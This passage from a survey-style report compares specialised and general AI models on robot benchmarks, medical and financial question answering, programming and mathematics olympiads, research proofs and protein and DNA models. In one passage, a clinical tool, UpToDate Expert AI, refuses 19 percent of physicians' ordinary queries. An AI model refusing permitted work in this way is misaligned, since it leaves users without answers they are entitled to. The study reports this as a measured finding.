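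The ranking includes two policies marked as trained on single tasks, SmolVLA and ACT, which succeeded 0.85 and 0.47 percent of the time. Both are small models, so their scores are poor evidence about specialisation. Almost all the other policies had some kind of broad robot training. Astra, a very broad model, therefore mostly beat moderately broad ones, and the ranking does not show how it would compare with a strong policy tuned for each task.

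Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real robots, but stopped after it repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. Astra succeeded completely in one of the 33 attempts they kept, stacking a set of bowls. Because they selected these attempts from an unfinished test, the count is not a success rate, but it gives little reason to expect the simulated ranking to hold for a physical arm.

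## Medicine and finance: specialised language models against general ones

Most knowledge in medicine and finance is written down. Textbooks, journal articles, company reports and news are largely public, so a general language model has already been trained on much of this material before anyone tries to specialise it. While a robot developer can add data on movements that the web does not contain, a developer of a medical model has to find material that general training left out, or train the model to use what it has already learned more effectively.

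### Four ways to specialise a language model

The most thorough way to specialise a language model is to pretrain a new one from random weights, with domain text as all or much of the data. Continued pretraining takes less compute because developers start from an existing base model and add only domain text, such as medical papers. Fine-tuning, whether by imitation or reinforcement learning, needs much less data and mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge. Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and build tools around a general model. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, a program searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question and adds them to the model's input.

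Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient with failing kidneys can take a drug whose dosing advice changed last month. A model whose pretraining ended last year won't have learned the new advice from it. Fine-tuning might teach the model to ask about kidney function before answering. Retrieval can find the new advice if it is in the documents being searched. Companies combine these methods and often keep the details secret, so a "medical AI" may be a model trained on medicine or a general model with a good medical search engine.

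### The first specialists and GPT-4

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters. Its developers pretrained it from random weights on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. It beat open general models of similar size on financial tasks. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month, and researchers at J.P. Morgan and Queen's University in Canada later compared the two on public financial tests. GPT-4 was better at judging the sentiment of financial news and at answering questions that required arithmetic on company reports. BloombergGPT was better at identifying the names of people, companies and places. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, but it was almost certainly much larger, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training on financial text.

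In May 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2, a version of the general PaLM 2 model fine-tuned on medical questions, scored 86.5 percent on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. That November, Microsoft researchers got 90.2 percent from GPT-4 by prompting alone. For each question, they gave the model similar questions it had already solved, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common answer from several attempts, each with the answer options in a different order. Google's next medical model, Med-Gemini, reached 91.1 percent in 2024, using a newer base model and web search for questions where its answers were uncertain.

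These comparisons do not isolate the effect of medical training, because the models were built from different base models. In 2024, Daniel Jeong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared medical models with their own general-purpose base models, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. When the prompt contained three worked examples, the medical version did significantly better in 12.1 percent of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2 percent, and the rest were ties. A likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the base models' training data already included much of the same medical literature.

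In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), medical versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 beat the originals on every test of clinical reasoning, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 beat all of them. But on a test of finding disease names in text, GPT-4 scored 71.3 out of 100, while the best published system scored 90.0. As in the comparison with BloombergGPT, the general model was weakest at a narrow extraction task with a fixed format.

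### Dedicated medical tools against general chatbots

Specialist systems gained more from retrieval than from medical training. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) reports that general models gave relevant, evidence-based answers to only 2 to 10 percent of its clinical questions. The figure was 24 percent for OpenEvidence, which retrieves medical literature, and 58 percent for ChatRWD, which can run a new comparative study when the literature has no answer. General chatbots can now search the web too, which removes part of that advantage.

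On 12 June 2026 the journal Nature Medicine published a comparison of OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models. Researchers at NYU Langone Health in New York and the University of Texas at Austin ran three tests, which Dennstädt describes in *Medicine*, an article for the German technology site heise. The first was 500 MedQA questions. The second was 500 tasks from HealthBench, which scores answers against criteria set by physicians. The third was 100 anonymised queries that NYU Langone doctors had typed into the hospital's own GPT system. Twelve US physicians scored the answers to these queries from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had produced them. Three physicians scored each answer.

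| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google Search AI Overview | n/a | n/a | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500 on MedQA, but the HealthBench gap was at least 14 points. The general models also did better on most of the doctors' individual queries, as well as on average, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The physicians' safety scores did not differ significantly between systems, although their written comments often mentioned safety-relevant omissions by OpenEvidence and Google's search summaries.

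UpToDate refused to answer 19 percent of the doctors' queries, while the general models refused 1 to 3 percent. These refusals could explain much of its low average, depending on how the physicians scored them. If every refusal was scored 1, UpToDate's actual answers would average about 3.7, slightly above Gemini's average.

The researchers suspect that general models' additional training data and faster development outweigh the benefits of later specialisation on medical data. They cannot confirm this because neither company publishes how its tool works. The oncologist Ido Wolf describes a similar experience in The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* (2026). When his team restricted models to chosen literature and guidelines, the answers did not necessarily improve and sometimes got worse. This is an impression from one hospital, but it suggests one way retrieval could make answers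 worse.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Peer reviewers had warned that general models may have trained on the answers to the public benchmarks, so the researchers added the doctors' queries. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, who was not involved, found the queries the most compelling part of the study, but noted that general models are more fluent and conversational, which may have raised their scores. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce the test because the researchers released only some of the queries.

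OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and published the paper after the company refused. Eric Oermann, who led the work, replied that the researchers had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by the results. A conflict of interest would not by itself explain the scores, because the physicians who gave them did not know which system had written each answer, though the researchers did choose the questions.

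OpenEvidence has since scored 100 percent on MedQA with a new model, Darwin, as Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. A general model already scores 97.4 percent, so the exam can barely distinguish between the best systems.

### Different questions, opposite result

Later in June, a larger study favoured the specialist. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence's answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search, on 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence during one week. The graders were 149 physicians from 36 US states, each judging answers to questions from their own specialty. They saw two answers side by side, without the systems' names, and either chose the better one or rated them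 about equal.

The main measure is the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system wins minus the percentage it loses. For accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0 percent of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 14.7 percent, so the difference for that pair is about 30 points. Averaged over all opponents, the results were:

| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
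| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence's biggest lead was in source quality, at +38.8. It also came first for completeness and for how easily a doctor could verify the answer.

OpenEvidence carried out the survey itself, although Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with the company and planned the statistics in advance. It emailed 12,000 physicians and only 1.2 percent completed the evaluation, so the graders may not be typical. About half had OpenEvidence accounts, and those without accounts also preferred its answers, but by a smaller margin. Length probably hurt GPT-5.5. Its answer was the shorter one in 83 percent of its comparisons, and every system won on accuracy more often than it lost when its answer was longer. Physicians who graded the same pair of answers showed only modest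 agreement after correction for chance.

Each study drew its real questions from users of the kind of system that performed better in it. The NYU doctors were using a GPT system, and the doctors in the other study had chosen to ask OpenEvidence. People learn what a tool is good at and ask it suitable questions, so each result may be right for that study's users. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but uses a general model for tricky cases.

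Both studies used HealthBench, so their results can be partly compared. OpenEvidence trailed by at least 14 points in the Nature Medicine study, but had an accuracy win difference of +14.1 when Feng and colleagues asked specialist physicians to compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions. The choice of grader seems unlikely to explain the difference. The Nature Medicine researchers used a panel of three AI models to grade the benchmarks, but when Feng and colleagues gave their own comparisons to AI judges, these generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best. The remaining possible explanations are the fixed scoring criteria, the newer versions of most of the systems and the choice of questions.

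Neither study measured what happened to patients. Ghassemi considers the evidence insufficient to claim that any of these systems improves their outcomes.

### Medical images, familiar and unfamiliar

Both studies compared commercial products whose training details are secret. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models, most of them from families with a general and a medical version of the same architecture and similar size, such as Google's Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma. The models had to diagnose diseases and answer questions about images from radiology, pathology, dermatology and ophthalmology.

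The medical models had their clearest advantage on familiar image types when they received no further training. Familiar types were those well represented in the models' training, such as CT scans and X-rays. Even under these conditions, the advantage appeared only on some datasets and in some model families.

The researchers then adapted the general models with a little training. For diagnosis, they froze the network and trained only a simple classifier on its activations, much like the probes for Othello-GPT. For answering questions, they trained the layer that passes image information to the language model and a small set of added weights. The adapted general models often matched or beat the best unadapted medical ones on familiar images. The medical models got no adaptation, so this comparison does not show that medical pretraining was worthless. A hospital faces the same choice when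 it decides whether to use a medical model as it comes or adapt a general one to its own images.

Unfamiliar images included laser scans of the back of the eye and a collection of mixed and uncommon types. For these images, the researchers adapted both versions in the same way, and the general models often did as well as the medical ones or better. Medical pretraining may therefore have reduced the models' breadth even within medicine. The evidence is not conclusive, because several developers disclose only part of their training data, which may have included some of these images.

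### Small specialists in science

Two papers from autumn 2026 tested whether specialist models in other sciences lead in their own fields. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared Meta's general Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) with two specialists that other developers had fine-tuned from the same base, cosmosage for cosmology and Chem-R for chemistry. The general model did better in all the sciences tested, particularly physics and chemistry. A second comparison included the general Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters), cosmosage and a chemistry model with 14 billion parameters, and the specialists again typically did not lead in their own fields.

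Marjanović and colleagues also cite the developers' papers on these three specialists as evidence that small specialists can beat large generalists on targeted tasks. Both findings can be true if the advantage is limited to tasks close to those the developers trained for. Cosmosage, for instance, is an assistant for cosmologists, and a physics exam covers much more than cosmology. Three specialists of this size are also too few to establish how often specialists outperform generalists, and their results don't show how very large specialists would perform.

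Much larger differences appear in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026), which covers astrophysics and genomics. AstroSage, an astronomy model with 8 billion parameters, answered 67.1 percent of 152 multiple-choice questions correctly. A general Qwen3.5 model answered 96.7 percent. (The general models in the main experiments had between 35 billion and 397 billion parameters.) On the three tasks that were not about text, the specialists were far ahead:

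| Task | Specialist | General model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating redshift, a guide to distance, from galaxy images | 0.753 | −2.701 |
| Finding promoters, the DNA regions where cells start reading genes | 0.746 | −0.030 |
| Predicting how RNA folds | 0.735 | 0.000 |

A perfect score on each is 1. A model that always guessed the average redshift would score 0 for redshift, and the general model did much worse than that.

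A general model can still solve such tasks by using the specialist. Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents built on the general models access to the specialists' weights and let them write their own code. The runs that finished closed 75 to 85 percent of the gap on average. The agents were much worse at recognising when they did not need a specialist. In the astronomy task, 99.8 percent of runs used AstroSage, and average accuracy was 68.5 percent, far below what the general model had achieved alone.

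### Bridgewater's private judgements

Specialist models can also outperform general ones on text if the correct answers are not public. In June 2026 the hedge fund Bridgewater and Thinking Machines Lab, a company that provides tools for tuning models, published an example. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes six tasks from investors' daily work, such as deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signals a change in interest rates, and where the boilerplate in an email begins.

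Investors can easily judge whether a news story is relevant to them but find it hard to explain why. An article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland was irrelevant, while one about his threat of new tariffs on China was relevant, although both combine geopolitics and finance. Leading commercial models averaged about 50 percent accuracy when the prompt only stated the task, and instructions written by experts raised this to the mid-70s. One improvement was to let the models label a story "relevant but uninteresting", which suits news of a small company's stock market listing. The best commercial model reached 78.2 percent, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies it as GPT-5.5.

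Bridgewater's researchers started from Qwen3-235B, an open general model that scored 44.8 percent before tuning. They first bought labels from non-experts, but many were wrong, so they trained a model on those labels, ran it on the same documents and sent Bridgewater's investors only the cases where its output differed from the label. This used the investors' time efficiently, because when a model fails to reproduce a label it was trained on, the case is probably hard or the label is wrong.

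Standard reinforcement learning raised the model to 73.5 percent, still below GPT-5.5. Three changes brought it to 84.7 percent. The researchers trained on one task at a time in rotation instead of mixing tasks within a batch, and they used a loss function that limits the influence of unusual attempts. They also kept the model close to a teacher by reducing the reward for each attempt:

r = reward − β × average(log p_student − log p_teacher)

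The average runs over the tokens in the attempt, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the student gives its answer a much higher probability than the teacher does, it loses some of its reward. The teacher is an earlier version of the same model. Every 20 steps, the current version replaces the teacher only if the current version's accuracy on separate validation examples has reached a new high.

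| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 84.7% |
| Without updating the teacher | 81.6% |
| Without the new loss function | 74.6% |
| Without the teacher penalty | 72.4% |
| Without rotating the tasks | 72.2% |

Removing any one of the last three would have left the specialist behind GPT-5.5, so expert labels alone were not enough to beat it. A less persistent team might have concluded that tuning does not work. The effect of rotation also suggests that the six tasks interfered with one another during training, even in a model with 235 billion parameters.

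The final model made about 30 percent fewer mistakes than GPT-5.5 and cost 13.8 times less per task to run. But The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the figures come from the companies' own evaluation, and Thinking Machines Lab sells the tuning service that the researchers used. The commercial models received only instructions, while the specialist trained on expert labels, so the experiment shows the value of those labels more than any benefit of a narrow model. Bridgewater's specialist, like the tuned robot policies, began as a broad model.

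### When a specialist pays for itself

Bridgewater has an unusual amount of private material to train on. Its *AIA Labs* lists fifty years of investment research, a database of economic and market data, and feedback from its investors, and calls these assets irreplaceable. Bridgewater is describing its own strengths, but the underlying argument is sound, because broader pretraining on public text cannot teach a model an organisation's private preferences, except where they resemble everyone else's. BloombergGPT also had private data, but its public tests mostly covered things a model could learn from public text.

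The Nature Medicine researchers make a similar allowance for medicine, suggesting that hospitals build their own models from institutional data and use general ones for less sensitive work. *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, applies the idea to individuals. It argues that the most useful assistants will specialise in one person and their surroundings, because the most important data appear only after that person starts using the system.

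A fixed task matters because it spreads the cost of specialising over many uses. Suppose labels and training cost $500,000, and each document costs 13.8 cents to process with a commercial model but 1 cent with the tuned model. The tuned model saves 12.8 cents per document, so it pays for itself after about 3.9 million documents. A large investment firm might process that many, but a small clinic will not. If the firm later decides that different news matters, it needs new labels and another training run, while the user of a general model can often just rewrite the prompt.

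A specialised model must also outperform general models for long enough to recover its cost. Bridgewater's researchers saw little progress from one commercial model to the next. GPT-5.4 cost 43 percent more than GPT-5.2 and was only marginally more accurate. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6, which could narrow the gap, although Bridgewater can also tune a newer open model on the labels it already has. A leading commercial model tuned on those labels might do better than either, but only Bridgewater has the labels needed to test this.

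## Mathematics and programming contests: purpose-built systems against general reasoning models

Anyone with the skill can check an answer in programming or mathematics, whereas only Bridgewater's investors could say which answers to their tasks were right. Contest judges run each program on hidden test cases, and a mathematician can check each step of a proof. The problems are also new each year, so a model whose training ended before the contest cannot have memorised the answers. Developers have entered both purpose-built systems and general reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

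### Two OpenAI systems on the same six problems

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for secondary school students. In 2024, contestants had ten hours for six problems and could submit up to 50 programs for each. The maximum score was 600 points, and a gold medal required about 360. Each problem consists of subtasks, which carry their own points.

OpenAI entered o1-ioi in a programming contest and describes the system in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The developers started from o1, a general reasoning model, and continued its reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. They also designed a strategy for choosing which programs to submit, similar to the one in DeepMind's earlier AlphaCode, which wrote up to a million programs for a problem and submitted ten.

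For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs. It also wrote generators for random test inputs and validators that checked whether an input obeyed the subtask's rules. It kept an input if at least 75 percent of the validators accepted it. The system then ran the candidates on 256 of these inputs and grouped programs with identical outputs into clusters. It ranked the clusters using a learned scoring function and the programs' results on the tests. Each submission from a cluster added a penalty to that cluster's score, which made the system less likely to use its 50 attempts on versions of the same solution. The developers set the size of these penalties by replaying earlier olympiads.

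With this help, o1-ioi scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. Fifty programs picked at random from the same candidates would have averaged 156. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just enough for gold. So the model could already write gold-medal programs in 2024, but the system could not reliably select them.

OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, the next general model in the series, without splitting them into subtasks. o3 scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem. It wrote 1,024 programs for each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate. This selection rule was still chosen by people, but it was very crude, and the model did the harder part of the selection itself. During reinforcement learning, o3 had learned to write a slow, simple program that was easy to get right,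 then compare its outputs with those of the fast program intended for submission.

OpenAI also estimated the systems' ratings on Codeforces, a site for programming contests:

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score with 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | n/a |
| o1 with extra training on programming | 1807 | 156 (random choice) |
| o1-ioi with the full strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

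Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, and about three quarters of that gain came from the hand-designed strategy. This is the cleanest comparison in the table because both versions share the same underlying model. The next general model, which did not use the strategy, scored 510 points higher than the specialised o1.

OpenAI concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning had made the hand-designed strategy unnecessary. This is a good example of Sutton's bitter lesson, which was about methods, but it is weaker evidence about the value of breadth. The supposed specialist was a tuned version of o1, itself a broad model, and o3 had more reinforcement learning and fresher data. A fair test of specialisation would have tuned o3 in the same way as o1 and measured whether it improved too.

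Hand-designed systems and specialised training are evidently still useful to teams outside the leading companies that cannot wait for a stronger model. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, combined the same steps (generating many candidates, clustering programs that behave alike, ranking and submitting in rotation) and reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. In September 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* went further, with a pipeline that covers collecting problems, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and repeated correction of answers during the contest.

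### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems worth seven points each, and students have two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced the two systems that made up the company's 2024 entry.

AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Proof steps replace chess moves, and Lean enforces the rules by rejecting any step that does not follow. Like AlphaZero, the system learns from its own successes, but it starts from a pretrained language model instead of random weights. To give it enough practice, DeepMind tuned a Gemini model to turn ordinary mathematics problems into Lean statements. During the olympiad, AlphaProof also trained on variations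 of the contest problem it was trying to solve.

AlphaGeometry 2 pairs a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that works out everything that follows from the points and lines in a diagram. When the engine cannot find a proof, the language model suggests an additional point or line. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that the system solved 84 percent of the olympiad's geometry problems from the previous 25 years, up from 54 percent for its predecessor. The system's formal language could express only 88 percent of the problems, so it solved about 95 percent of those. Most of its failures were problems the language could not express.

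McKay reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Scores Silver at International Math Olympiad* that the two systems together solved four problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. They failed on both problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Unlike students, the systems had people translate the problems into formal language for them first, and Nover points out in *Google’s own mathlete* that they also had unlimited time. One solution took minutes, but others took up to three days.

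### Gold medals in ordinary language

A year later, two general models reached the gold-medal standard without using a formal language. One was Google's Deep Think, a version of Gemini described in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). The other was an unnamed experimental model from OpenAI.

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini Deep Think | OpenAI's model |
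|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Points out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Form of the problems | Formal language, translated by people | Ordinary language | Ordinary language |
| Time | Up to three days for a problem | Contest limit | Contest limit |
| Graders | Mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, under the olympiad's rules | Official olympiad coordinators | Former medallists |

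The 2024 and 2025 contests had different problems, so the seven-point difference means little by itself. It matters more that the general models worked within the students' time limit, read the problems in the same form as the students, and wrote their proofs in prose.

They had still received some mathematical preparation. Google's researchers, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, said they had trained Gemini with reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, among other things, and gave it more thinking time, a set of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints for olympiad questions. This help was tailored to the olympiad, although it was far less than most contestants get from their coaches.

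OpenAI described its model as even more general. Noam Brown, one of its researchers, wrote that "this isn't an IMO-specific model", in a thread Willison quotes, and contrasted it with programs that other teams had spent years building to master one game. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the core team was three researchers, who spent two months on the final stage of the work. The model used no tools, so it had no proof checker and could not run code.

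This surprised people who understood the problem well. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and a program cannot grade a proof several pages long by comparing it with an answer key. A month before the results, the mathematician Terence Tao said that nobody could hire enough people to grade such proofs. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that prediction markets put the chance of an AI gold that year below 20 percent. AlphaProof had avoided the difficulty by working in Lean, which checks proofs automatically. OpenAI had apparently found a way to train on work that is hard to check, but critics complained that it did not disclose the method, so it is hard to judge how much the training had to do with mathematics.

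Breadth alone was not enough to win gold. Elon Musk called the gold medals borderline trivial for AI, but *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* responds that Grok 4, his own company's general model, had scored 11.9 percent. The difference between Grok 4 and the two winners must have come from how the companies trained their models or how much computation they used.

### From contest problems to open ones

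Olympiad problems have known solutions that a good student can find in an afternoon. In 2026, people began using general models on unsolved problems, and the models needed less and less help.

In February OpenAI attempted the ten research problems of a challenge called First Proof, with its researchers interacting manually with the models. In *First Proof submissions* (2026), the company estimated that at least five of its proofs were likely correct and withdrew its earlier confidence in a sixth. In May another OpenAI model settled an 80-year-old question about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. By August an internal version of GPT-6 Astra had produced the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The computation would have cost about $2,000 in total at the public price of Sol, another OpenAI model. People still prepared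 the manuscripts with the model.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that the company's publicly available Claude Fable reproduced about half of the ten results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, which reports his claim, calls for a more careful comparison and criticizes OpenAI for not disclosing how many problems its model had tried and failed to solve.

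OpenAI did disclose that it gave a newer internal model about 4,000 problems. On 6 October it published 722 of that model's manuscripts, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a publishable result. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. One exception to the standard procedure was a paper on the Riemann zeta function, which a person edited for readability. The average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

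The same model had already solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, using far more computation. The problem is whether the smooth motion of a fluid, as described by the Navier–Stokes equations, can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that a group of 10,000 agents showed that it can. The agents worked for about 88 hours and produced some 130 billion tokens on this problem, according to OpenAI figures quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, that output would cost about $6.5 million.

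The October release shows that a system no longer has to be built around formal mathematics to produce a large amount of new mathematics. These results do not directly rank generalists against specialists, which would require running a purpose-built prover of the same generation on the same 4,000 problems with the same budget.

### How general the models are

OpenAI has repeatedly described its mathematical models as general. It attributes the 2025 gold to a general-purpose reasoning model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI said the model behind the May result was not trained specifically for mathematics, designed to search through proof strategies, or aimed at that problem. It describes the October model in much less detail. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls it an "internal frontier model" that the company is working to release,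 and does not mention how much mathematics it trained on. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says training began on 28 August, four days before the effort on the Millennium problems started. That would be very little time to train a frontier model from random weights, so the company probably started from an existing one.

A general-purpose model may still have had a great deal of mathematical training. Problems with checkable answers are convenient for reinforcement learning, and a developer can train a model on millions of them and still truthfully say that it is not a mathematics model. Some of the research mathematics used in training may even have come from users. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had worked on related fluid equations for almost a year and put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI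 says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before the two published it, and that the proofs differ significantly. It also says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely.

The models' performance outside mathematics is better evidence of their breadth than the label "general". An early version of GPT-6 Astra found the ten results in August, and GPT-6 Astra also outperformed every public robot policy in simulation. AlphaProof, by contrast, can write only Lean. A broad model can still be weak in some areas. OpenAI's o3 passed the gold threshold in programming but played weak chess, though it played at its low effort setting.

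Between 2024 and 2026 the systems became broader, but they also had newer base models, more reinforcement learning and often far more computation per problem. Any of these other changes could account for most of the progress. To isolate the effect of breadth, a developer could train one copy of the October model further on mathematics alone, give another copy the same amount of varied training, and compare the two on new problems. OpenAI's work on o1 comes closest to this experiment, and in it the specialised version clearly did better.

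In both programming and mathematics, the purpose-built systems' lead over general models was short. OpenAI's o1-ioi competed in September 2024, and by February 2025 the company had published a higher score for o3, a general model. DeepMind's formal mathematics systems led for a year. Such short leads leave little time to recover the cost of a purpose-built system.

### Proof checkers

One specialised part, the proof checker Lean, is still in use, but its role has changed. Lean has no learned weights and encodes only logic, and it checks the work of much broader models. AlphaProof searched inside Lean, so each step was checked before the next one began. For the August results, OpenAI's model found the arguments first and formalised them afterwards. This lets the model reason in whatever way works, but an error can go undetected until the argument is formalised.

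Many of the October manuscripts have a Lean version, but OpenAI warned that some of those without one could have issues. A general model can write a wrong proof that looks right, and specialists cannot quickly read 722 papers, so Lean's checker has become more valuable as models have produced more proofs.

General models now also do the translation into Lean. In 2024, people had to translate six school-level problems into formal language before DeepMind's systems could start on them. For the Navier–Stokes proof, GPT-6 Astra produced and verified the formal version in 17 hours.

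## Proteins, genomes and abstract patterns: large models trained without human knowledge

Almost all the systems that won medals in mathematics and programming were built around a language model, so even the purpose-built ones started with a good deal of human knowledge. Biology provides a cleaner test of what narrow data can do. Several of the largest biology models start from random weights and train only on protein or DNA sequences. They used far more computation than the chess transformer or Othello-GPT, so they should have become general if scale alone were enough.

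### What the models predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. DNA is a long string of four kinds of nucleotides, written A, C, G and T, that contains the instructions for how and when to build proteins. A network can process either kind of string much as it processes text.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence. It needs solved examples to learn from, which come from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that researchers have determined in the laboratory. Biohub, a nonprofit research organisation, warns that models trained on this archive may do worse on types of protein that are rare in it.

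Protein language models can train on sequences whose structure nobody knows. The ESM models learn to predict hidden amino acids. The latest, ESMC, trained on about 2.8 billion sequences, according to its developer, Biohub (2026), and its largest version has 6 billion parameters. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimates that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as specialised predictors such as AlphaFold.

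The Evo models, from a project led by the Arc Institute, learn to predict the next nucleotide in a genome. Arc Institute's *Evo* describes the first model, which had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion nucleotides from prokaryotes, simple organisms such as bacteria. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe its successor in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides from every domain of life, and can process a million nucleotides at once.

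Training Evo 2 took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 70 percent of the training compute of Qwen3-14B, a general language model from Alibaba, and more than 20 times the European Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. xTrimoPGLM, a protein language model with 100 billion parameters, used six times the threshold, according to the compute estimate in Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Evo 2 can complete a gene, but neither model can produce language or pictures, so neither would count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines.

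### What they learn beyond the target

It is hard to predict a protein's hidden amino acids well without knowing something about its shape. Two amino acids far apart in the chain may touch once the protein folds. If evolution replaces one with a bulkier kind, a smaller kind often has to replace the other to make room, so a model that has learned that the two touch can predict either one from the other. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports that ESMC's internal representations predictably contain more information about structure as training compute rises.

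Biohub then used those representations to build ESMFold2, which outputs the positions of atoms. According to Scientific American, Biohub claims that ESMFold2 surpasses AlphaFold 3. That would support pretraining on a broad range of proteins, but ESMFold2 also trained on known structures, so it is a specialist built on a broader protein model. Biohub's researchers used it to design small proteins to attach to five targets in cancer and immunology. Depending on the target, 36 to 88 percent of the designs attached in laboratory tests.

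Sequence models can also estimate how harmful a mutation is without seeing any examples labelled harmful or harmless, which is called zero-shot prediction. The usual score is the logarithm of the ratio of the mutated sequence's probability to the original's. Suppose a model gives the natural amino acid at one position a probability of 0.40 and a substitute 0.004. The score is ln(0.01), or −4.6, which suggests that evolution has selected against this change. If the substitute had a probability of 0.36, the score would be −0.1 and the change would look harmless.

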